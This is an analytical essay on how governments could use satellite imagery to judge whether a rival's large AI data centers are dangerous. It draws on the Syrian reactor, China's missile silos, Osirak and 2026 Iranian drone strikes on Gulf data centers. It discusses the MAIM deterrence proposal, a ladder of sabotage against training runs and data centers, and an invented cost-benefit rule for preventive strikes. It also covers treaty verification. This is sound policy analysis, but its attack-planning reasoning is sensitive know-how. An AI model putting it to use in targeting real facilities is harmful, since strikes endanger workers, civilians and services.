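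The directive gives each likelihood term a range. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. In the example above, a site with both warning signs would be "unlikely" to serve a secret bid for dominance, and a president who heard only that word might not realize the chance was two in five. Agencies have known for decades that such words can mislead. According to *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976.

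Confidence levels have caused more trouble, because an earlier, 2007 version of the directive required them but didn't define them. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that agencies used the term inconsistently as a result.

A warning about an invented gigawatt site might separate the judgments like this:

| Judgment | Likelihood | Confidence | What would change it |
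|---|---|---|---|
| The site is a running AI data center | Almost certain | High, because images and company records agree | A thermal image showing cold cooling machines |
| It has more than 1 GW of IT power | 90 percent, based on an estimate of 1.4 GW | Moderate, because there is only one estimate | A permit or a utility's records |
| It serves a secret bid for dominance | 42 percent | Low, because the base rate is a guess | A paying customer or an informant's report |

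A single overall verdict on this site would be misleading, because officials could mistake near-certainty that the building is running AI chips for near-certainty about what the owner wants.

### A reactor in the Syrian desert

American intelligence agencies faced this problem in 2007 with a building in eastern Syria. Officials explained the case to reporters the following April in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

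In 2001 the agencies obtained information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and high-level Syrian officials. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they didn't know where any project might be. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images of the area only after that, and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

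The images didn't show what the building was for. It had no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling system of the size a reactor would need. Syria had built it in a canyon, added thin walls and a light roof to disguise its shape, and put the cooling water in an underground tank. The agencies looked back through older images, but the only sharp ones were taken after the exterior was finished, when the reactor's outline was no longer exposed.

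In the spring of 2007, analysts obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside a building in Syria, during its construction. These showed the steel lining of a reactor vessel and the tubes for control rods, arranged like those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to those in satellite images to confirm that both showed the same building. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. When Syria demolished the ruins, it exposed concrete structures that matched the photographs.

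The agencies told President Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and that confidence rose after the strike. They had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel or any work on a warhead.

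The officials still believed that the reactor was for weapons. No power lines ran from it, it was poorly suited to research, and they could think of no other reason to produce the plutonium. One of them told the reporters that low confidence didn't mean they were less sure, only that they had less direct evidence. This baffled many listeners, and one reporter asked whether the Americans had told Israel about the low confidence. The same day, the White House said in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that it had "good reason to believe" that the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes". An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Cloak and stagger*, called the episode linguistic fumbling. Syria denied everything, and President Assad described the building as a military site under construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian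 Nuclear Ties*.

A data center analyst could easily end up in the same position, sure what the building is without knowing what program it serves. The American officials could reason by elimination because a hidden reactor without power lines has hardly any innocent uses, so the base rate favored their conclusion. A gigawatt data center has obvious innocent uses, and the same reasoning would justify much less certainty about its purpose.

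### Counting silos before missiles

Analysts can count structures and still be unsure for a long time what is inside them, as happened with China's missile silos. Hans Kristensen, who leads nuclear research at the Federation of American Scientists, found the first clue in a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. As his colleague Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*, Kristensen traced the exercise to a desert training area, where crews were building silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the weather and blocked the view from space, but they were distinctive enough to search for.

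In the summer of 2021, researchers used them to find three more silo fields. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the Washington Post reported on June 30 that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, had identified about 119 silos near Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists announced 110 near Hami on July 26, and a US Air Force institute publicized a possible third field in Inner Mongolia on August 12. Kristensen and colleagues now count 320 silos at the three sites.

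Analysts even had to check whether the sites in China were missile silos. By November 2021, crews had removed the covers from more than 40 of them, revealing what looked like silo hatches. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* still called the sites "suspected" or "apparent" silos. It warned against confirmation bias and described another site with similar spacing that sharper images showed was for wind turbines.

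Nobody outside the Chinese government knew how many missiles the silos would hold. Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a reprint of the Washington Post story, noted that there could be far fewer missiles than silos, because China had used decoys before. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, who found the Yumen field, disagreed in their *Chinese ICBM Silos*. Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that China was building more silos than missiles, so that the United States would have to aim at all of them, while Eveleth was neutral. The United States had considered a similar "shell game" for its own missiles in the 1970s. The satellite count of 320 silos was consistent with 32 warheads, if China filled a tenth of them with single-warhead missiles, and with 640, if it filled them all with two-warhead missiles.

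The public already had a precise count of the silos, but the first public estimates of how many held missiles came later, from the Pentagon. Its 2024 report on China's military stated that China had loaded at least some of them. In December 2025, four and a half years after the silos were discovered, its next report raised this to more than 100, or about a third. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team hasn't found enough evidence in commercial images to confirm this, and that the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications. Kristensen and colleagues checked images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they note that it could have happened unseen.

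A loaded silo may not work. American intelligence reports in early 2024 described Chinese silo lids that didn't open properly, and that spring Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles.

The purpose of China's silos is still in dispute. Some American officials see them as part of an attempt to match the United States. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders are following their old standard, a force that can survive an attack and strike back, but needed a larger force once the United States became their main adversary. Either aim would require many silos, so counting more of them won't settle the dispute.

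### Buildings without chips

Satellites can count data centers and missile silos, but the danger depends on what is inside, and the owner can fill either one later. Assuming that every finished data hall is full of chips would be the same mistake as assuming that each of the 320 silos holds a missile.

Data centers differ from missile silos in some ways that help the analyst. A silo looks the same with or without a missile, but a hall full of working chips gives off heat, so outsiders can look for moving fans and warm machinery. Empty silos are also useful to their owner, because an enemy has to aim at them. An empty gigawatt data center would earn nothing and cost roughly $13 billion, if computing hardware is two-thirds of the cost of a fully equipped one, so its owner has a strong reason to fill it quickly. When halls do stand empty, the likely cause is a shortage of chips or power, and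 analysts can look for evidence of that elsewhere.

Data centers are also harder to interpret than missile silos. Everybody agrees that a nuclear missile in a silo is a weapon, even if they dispute the strategy behind it. An analyst who confirms that a data center is full of chips still doesn't know whether they serve customers or something a rival should fear.

### Errors in both directions

Official estimates of China's nuclear forces have been badly wrong in both directions. Kristensen and colleagues report that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. More recent estimates have been too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the American general in charge of nuclear forces in 2025 as saying that China had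 "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made", although this is not true of the 1984 projection. An agency embarrassed by one kind of error may also overcorrect and make the other.

The easiest mistake with data centers is probably to read a commercial boom as a state project. The rapid construction in Ulanqab could look like wartime mobilization to someone who didn't know how many Chinese companies wanted computing power. American developers also rush and hide behind shell companies. Competition between companies explains both the speed and the secrecy, so seeing both is little more of a warning than seeing one.

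Treating announced plans as existing capacity causes a different kind of false alarm. The 115,000 Nvidia chips in the Xinjiang filings and the opening date that Khazna gave for Ajman were plans, and a government that treated them as facts would have overestimated its rival's capacity or expected it too soon. Analysts can avoid this by keeping separate totals for what owners have announced, what they have built and what is running. Kristensen and colleagues similarly list silos separately from the missiles and warheads that might go in them.

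The opposite error is to miss a secret program because everyone is watching the largest sites. In the invented example, the two indicators together catch 72 percent of the secret projects at gigawatt sites. If half of all secret projects ran at smaller sites that nobody examined, the analysts would catch only 36 percent of the total. Even thorough records of the large sites would not show this gap, so the analysts could think they were safer than they were.

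China's nuclear forces may be another example of this. The Tribune's *China's opaque nuclear-weapon ambitions raise red flags* describes a 2026 Reuters report on two large complexes in the desert southwest of Hami, 140 km and 230 km from the silo field. China had built them over the previous six years, and each has more than 80 concrete pads, apparently for truck-mounted equipment. Private researchers had spent much of that time studying the nearby silos. Intelligence agencies may have known about the complexes all along, but the public debate had focused on the silos.

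A government that warns about every site with suspicious images will miss few secret projects but raise about 20 false alarms per 100 commercial sites. If it waits for both signs, it will raise about two false alarms but miss more than a quarter of the secret projects. Analysts can calculate these rates for ministers, who have to decide which kind of error they would rather risk.

### When private analysts publish first

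Until recently, a government that discovered something alarming could usually choose when to reveal it. The Bush administration kept its evidence about the Syrian reactor from the public for more than seven months after the Israeli strike. Officials explained that disclosure could have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate, and that they wanted to avoid a wider war. Secrecy also had drawbacks. Members of Congress complained about a "veil of secrecy", The Washington Times (2008) reported. International nuclear inspectors received the American intelligence only in April 2008, according to an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, and by then Syria had buried the site.

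The Chinese silo fields became public in a different way. The day after the Washington Post published the Yumen discovery, the American government called China's buildup "concerning", as DW reported in *US expresses alarm over China nuclear buildup* (2021). After the Hami announcement, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, came close to confirming the finding on Twitter. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg suggest in Good Authority, a political science site, that it had probably known about the silos for a long time. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy toward China.

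They argue that commercial satellite images can push leaders toward confrontation by stirring up the public, and that governments can also exploit private discoveries. For example, the private discovery of China's missile silos let U.S. Strategic Command discuss them without revealing what its own satellites had seen. China may also have wanted outsiders to find them, especially if it planned to hide a few missiles among many silos, because empty silos work as decoys only if an enemy sees them.

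The loss of control matters because checking takes time. American agencies had indications of a Syrian project in 2005 and reached a firm conclusion in the spring of 2007, while nobody outside the government was asking them for an answer. In 2021 officials had a day to answer. If a private analyst announced that a rival had a secret gigawatt site, a government could face demands to respond before its own experts had looked for customers, checked the chips or considered other explanations. Corrections usually attract less attention than the original claim. Epoch AI nearly halved its published estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site, though hardly anyone had been treating the original number as an emergency.

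Most AI data centers are less likely to cause such a shock, because their owners announce them first to attract investors. Unannounced sites are riskier. Joe Webster wrote in his article about Beijing Military City that he had no public evidence of AI computing there, but a headline based on the article could easily drop that caveat. Korda worries that researchers without proper training will spread reckless or mistaken analyses, and that faked images will make this worse.

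Private analysts can also reduce tensions. Korda writes that diplomats have used independent estimates of nuclear forces to talk to foreign counterparts without revealing secrets. These estimates can be accurate. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague calculated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads, just before the government disclosed the real number, 5,113. Estimates for China are less certain because China publishes much less. But an official in Beijing or an American senator who suspects that American intelligence is exaggerating the size of a Chinese data center can compare the claim with Epoch AI's figure.

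## Deciding what to do with the warning

A government with a credible warning about a rival's data center can keep watching, protest, negotiate or try to stop the project. The best-known plan for stopping one is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

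They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival used superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to gain a monopoly on power. Each country should expect the others to disable any project that seemed headed that way, which should discourage everyone from trying. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

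### From espionage to missiles

The plan describes increasingly drastic steps. A state begins by spying on its rival's projects to learn what to target. It can then secretly sabotage them, for example by getting an insider to tamper with training data or having hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If this fails, it can launch cyberattacks that the victim will notice, against a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant. The next steps are physical attacks on data centers, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think are probably unnecessary, and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

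Each step requires different knowledge, and satellite images provide only some of it.

| Step | What the attacker has to know | What satellite images contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Which sites and companies are worth spying on | A list of large sites and roughly when each will open |
| Secret sabotage | Which training run matters and who has access to it | Almost nothing |
| Open cyberattack | Which cooling and power equipment the site depends on | The equipment's type and location, but not the software that controls it |
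| Physical attack | Where the site is and how far construction has got | Nearly everything except what the chips are doing |
| Threats against other targets | Whether the rival's leaders are behind the project | Almost nothing |

Of the options that target the data center itself, satellite images are most useful for the most violent one, a missile strike. A government with good satellites and poor spies would know exactly where to aim, but would have little idea whether a training run was worth sabotaging or how to do it.

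Hendrycks and colleagues assume rivals can easily see large data centers from orbit and that moving them underground isn't practical. They estimate an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They recommend putting large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They also want governments to learn to tell dangerous projects from consumer services, partly through inspections. They compare this openness to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

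### Whether rivals can see enough

MAIM works only if each side can tell how far the other's AI has advanced. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither side can do this reliably. In one of his examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and start their sabotage plans, but China is only preparing a national cloud service. If they instead missed a real breakthrough, China could gain a lasting advantage before Washington reacted.

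Arnold thinks counting chips and data centers is a poor way to measure progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. He cites the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised officials from two American administrations in January 2025. He also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and at many companies and sites at once. He warns that spying good enough to follow a rival's progress would also be good enough to steal its methods, so it could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

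Other critics share the concern. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, partly because it is hard to see a rival approaching the critical threshold. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody can monitor MAIM's red lines and doubts that sabotage could keep a rival from making progress.

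Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They name one red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, without human help. They write that most projections have this taking months to years, whereas Abecassis worried that it could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

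Satellite images largely avoid Arnold's worry about espionage, because a picture of a cooling tower doesn't help anyone copy a model, and the major powers have tolerated each other's satellites since the 1960s. They also partly solve the problem of many sites, at least for the largest ones. They reveal little about algorithms. Nobody could have predicted R1 from satellite images, although R1 is better evidence that a follower can catch up at low cost than that a country could leap ahead unseen.

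The biggest gap is that an intelligence recursion, the red line itself, could begin on existing chips without any outward sign. Satellite images can show which countries have enough computing capacity to attempt one, but not whether anyone has started. A government that relied on them would have to draw its red line earlier, at something visible such as a very large data center, and would then be threatening companies that mostly serve paying customers.

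Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these difficulties would exist without MAIM. But they expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand the stakes. If that happens while intelligence remains poor, a false alarm becomes more likely to lead to an attack.

Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat adds little. A state that gives in loses its AI program, about what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The objection is convincing for a spoiled training run, which sets the owner back by months. It is weaker for a bombed data center, because a state that gave in by stopping only its most dangerous research would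 keep tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and all its customers. The threat may therefore have to be physical to deter a rival. Satellite images help with physical attacks, which also carry the greatest risk of war.

### Why early action is tempting

A very large site usually takes a year or more to build, so a rival has time to think. But an attack does more damage as the site nears completion. An attack on a half-built campus cuts off no customers and destroys at most about $13 billion of buildings and equipment per gigawatt. Once the chips are installed, an attack could destroy about $25 billion more per gigawatt and cut off banks and hospitals that may depend on the site. An early attack could still kill many people, since thousands may be working on the site.

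A simple rule shows how this affects the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous, *D* the harm it would do if it succeeded, *s* the share of that harm an attack would prevent, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *D*).

The numbers below are invented, with *D* set at 100.

| | Half-built site | Running site |
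|---|---|---|
| Cost of attacking (*C*) | 10 | 50 |
| Share of the harm prevented (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability needed to justify an attack | 20 percent | 62.5 percent |

The rule requires the least evidence for an attack while a site is half-built, which is also when the least evidence is available. In the earlier example of 100 gigawatt sites, a site with suspicious images and no visible customers had a 42 percent chance of being secret. A government following the rule would attack that site while it was half-built but leave it alone once it was running. But hardly anyone can check a half-built site for customers, because it has no chips for them to use. Based on the images alone, the chance was 8 percent, which is too low for an attack. A government that thought defeat three times as bad as assumed here would need only about 7 percent, so it would attack, and would usually hit a commercial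 site.

The case for attacking early also depends on how much the attack would achieve, which might be very little. Chips that hadn't yet arrived at the site would survive, and their owner could install them elsewhere, perhaps within months if it builds as fast as SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2. A country with many large sites, such as the United States, could also keep training at the others. If destroying one unfinished site prevented only a tenth of the harm, even the government that fears defeat three times as much would need a 33 percent probability to justify the attack.

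Fear of being attacked can push a government further. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects its rival to strike if the rival believes that side is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

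### What happened after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-supplied nuclear reactor outside Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian jets had bombed the research center there in September 1980, but the CIA judged in a report that they had hit only secondary buildings, according to FlaglerLive. The Israeli government said that bombing the reactor after start-up would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The construction schedule therefore set a deadline for the attack, and the arrival of chips might set one for an attack on a data center.

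The evidence that Iraq was about to build a bomb was thin. According to USC Dornsife, a 2011 journal article that included interviews with scientists from the program described Iraq's nuclear weapons effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized". France had also promised to shut down the reactor if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons. Reiter doubts that the attack delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was badly suited to producing plutonium (*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*).

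Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct what followed Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. She found that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons program that hadn't existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. She concludes that preventive attacks can raise the long-term risk from the country they target.

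This is one case, and nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor. Syria offers some evidence on the other side, since there is no good public evidence that it built another reactor after Israel bombed the first in 2007. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare, so there are few other cases to learn from.

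Iraq also moved its work from a reactor that foreigners knew about to places they didn't, and inspectors learned the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. A country that lost a gigawatt campus could divide its remaining chips among smaller buildings. That would make large training runs slower and more expensive, but the attacker would no longer have a large construction site to watch. The political effect could be worse, because the attack could create the state project that the rival had feared. The American government leaves most AI development to companies, but an attack on one of their sites would give it a strong reason to take control of the work and keep it secret.

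### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon divides each region's computing among separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, disrupting banks, payment companies and the taxi service Careem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

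Iran carried out these wartime attacks in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, not to prevent an American lead in AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted work for the American military there. Amazon declined to comment, and an Air Force contractor said that classified work was kept in the United States, though other data from contractors might have been affected.

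The same applies to Iran's threat against Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt data center that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that on April 3, a general in the Revolutionary Guards published a video that included satellite imagery of the site. He threatened to destroy the data center if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, as it had threatened to do, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). So Iran used the imagery to try to deter bombing in a war that was already under way.

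The video included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's exact location, near an air base that hosts American troops, wasn't publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran therefore knew the location well enough to target the site, and publishing it took almost no effort.

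The strikes are good evidence that drones can put large data centers out of action for a long time. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April, and by late October the company still hadn't restored its services in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but the claim came from the Revolutionary Guards themselves.

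The strikes were much less successful at stopping construction. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work at Stargate UAE "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and the site's first 200 MW were due to open by the end of 2026. Iran could reach these sites with cheap drones, but China would have to hit targets thousands of kilometers away in a nuclear-armed country, so the Gulf strikes are weak evidence of whether it would try.

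Attacks on data centers may be most likely during a war that starts for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A data center's military customers would give either side a justification for attacking it. Mehr News' *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* sets out an argument already circulating in Iran, that a data center serving both the economy and the armed forces is no longer protected as a civilian facility.

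### How builders respond

The Emirates had planned a single five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. The Straits Times reports that the government will now probably spread the remaining phases across the country. It is also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The plans aren't final, and G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

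Spreading an AI program across many sites makes it harder to destroy and harder to measure. A rival that watched only for one-gigawatt sites would miss ten sites of 500 MW. If it did notice them, it could think they were spread out to avoid its red line when the purpose was to protect them from drones.

Protecting data centers is expensive, which is one reason to expect most builders to do little until somebody attacks them. EnterpriseAM lists options from nets and jamming equipment to missile interceptors and underground construction. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the publication that data centers are "soft targets" and that hardening them makes building in the Gulf less profitable. He had opposed American companies building there even before the war.

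Strategists disagree about whether protection makes war less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) instead recommends making the whole American AI industry resilient enough that an attack would gain little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

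Both positions have a Cold War precedent. Strategists generally thought that hardened missile silos made war less likely because they left little to gain from striking first. Many thought that nationwide missile defenses made war more likely because a protected country might attack without fearing retaliation. If a rival believes that a data center runs ordinary business, protecting it is like hardening a silo. If the rival believes it will produce a decisive weapon, protection looks more like a missile shield, and the rival has a reason to attack before the protection is built. Satellite images can't establish a site's purpose, so governments could disagree about whether the same bunker is reassuring or threatening.

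Builders who fear attack also have reasons to hurry. They can start with an existing building, generate their own power and switch on each hall as soon as it is ready, as companies already do for commercial reasons. Building faster shortens the period in which a rival can attack an unfinished site, but it gives the rival's analysts less time to look for innocent explanations of the construction.

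Secrecy helps only against observers with poor intelligence-gathering. Keeping Stargate UAE's location out of the press didn't stop Iran from finding it. Secrecy also hides evidence that would reassure a rival, such as rental contracts, so a commercial owner who hides its tenants makes its site look more dangerous.

Owners could publish that evidence instead. If a company disclosed its customers, opening dates and how many chips it has, a rival could rule out the worst explanation at many sites and check some of the claims by satellite. But the information would also help an attacker choose targets, and it would have to be more accurate than announcements such as Khazna's first schedule for Ajman.

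Openness about data centers can't prove what a government will do with the AI systems inside them, so it wouldn't remove the fears about American intentions that Patell and Guest describe. Governments could at least make the consequences of an attack clearer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the United States has no national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems and infrastructure, and calls this a significant gap. It proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a short public statement of possible responses, such as sanctions.

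### Checking declared sites

The same pictures could support an agreement. The United States and China could each declare all their data centers above a certain size, promise not to exceed an agreed capacity at any of them, and check the other's list by satellite. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage threats as the way to reach such a deal, because states won't hurry to accept inspection without a strong reason.

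An agreement would remove much of the guesswork. Analysts now estimate the capacity of each cooling machine from its size, but an owner could declare the exact model, and a satellite could count the machines. Images could also show whether construction had paused as promised, and thermal images might confirm that a site was switched off.

Without such declarations, small violations would often go unnoticed. Suppose the limit is 1 GW of IT power per site, and inspectors object only when their estimate exceeds 1.4 GW, so that they accuse an honest owner no more than about one time in ten. With the usual errors in power estimates, inspectors would catch a site with a true capacity of 1.2 GW only about 28 percent of the time, and a 2 GW site about 91 percent of the time. Taking more pictures wouldn't help much, because a mistake about the type of machine would skew the estimate from every picture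 in the same way.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing or reveal small undeclared sites. An agreement that restricted training runs would need inspectors or devices inside the buildings, and one that limited a country's total capacity would need records of chip production. Satellites would be most useful for checking the part of an agreement that concerns large buildings.

The nuclear treaties provide a precedent for protecting this kind of observation. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites, to check compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites when they were used for this purpose, and not to impede the checks through deliberate concealment. The ban on concealment didn't require either side to change its existing construction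 practices. A similar exemption for data centers would allow China's indoor substations and Amazon's buildings without visible fans, so negotiators might want a stricter rule.

Later agreements deliberately made some things easier to see. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States cut up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open so that satellites could confirm their destruction. A data center owner could do the same with cooling machines it had agreed to remove.

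Treaty limits worked better when they described something visible. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's own territory, facing outward. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, and the dispute over its purpose lasted until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Its location, however, had been clear from the first pictures. For data centers, a limit on the number of cooling machines or the size of the substation would be easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous training.

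These protections have weakened. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The old rule against interfering with satellites also covered only governments' own satellites. Most countries and private researchers rely on commercial pictures, which suppliers can withhold, as American companies did during the Iran war. An agreement on data centers could require that pictures of declared sites stay on sale in a crisis. China never joined the 1972 treaty or New START, so Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate their own rule against interference.
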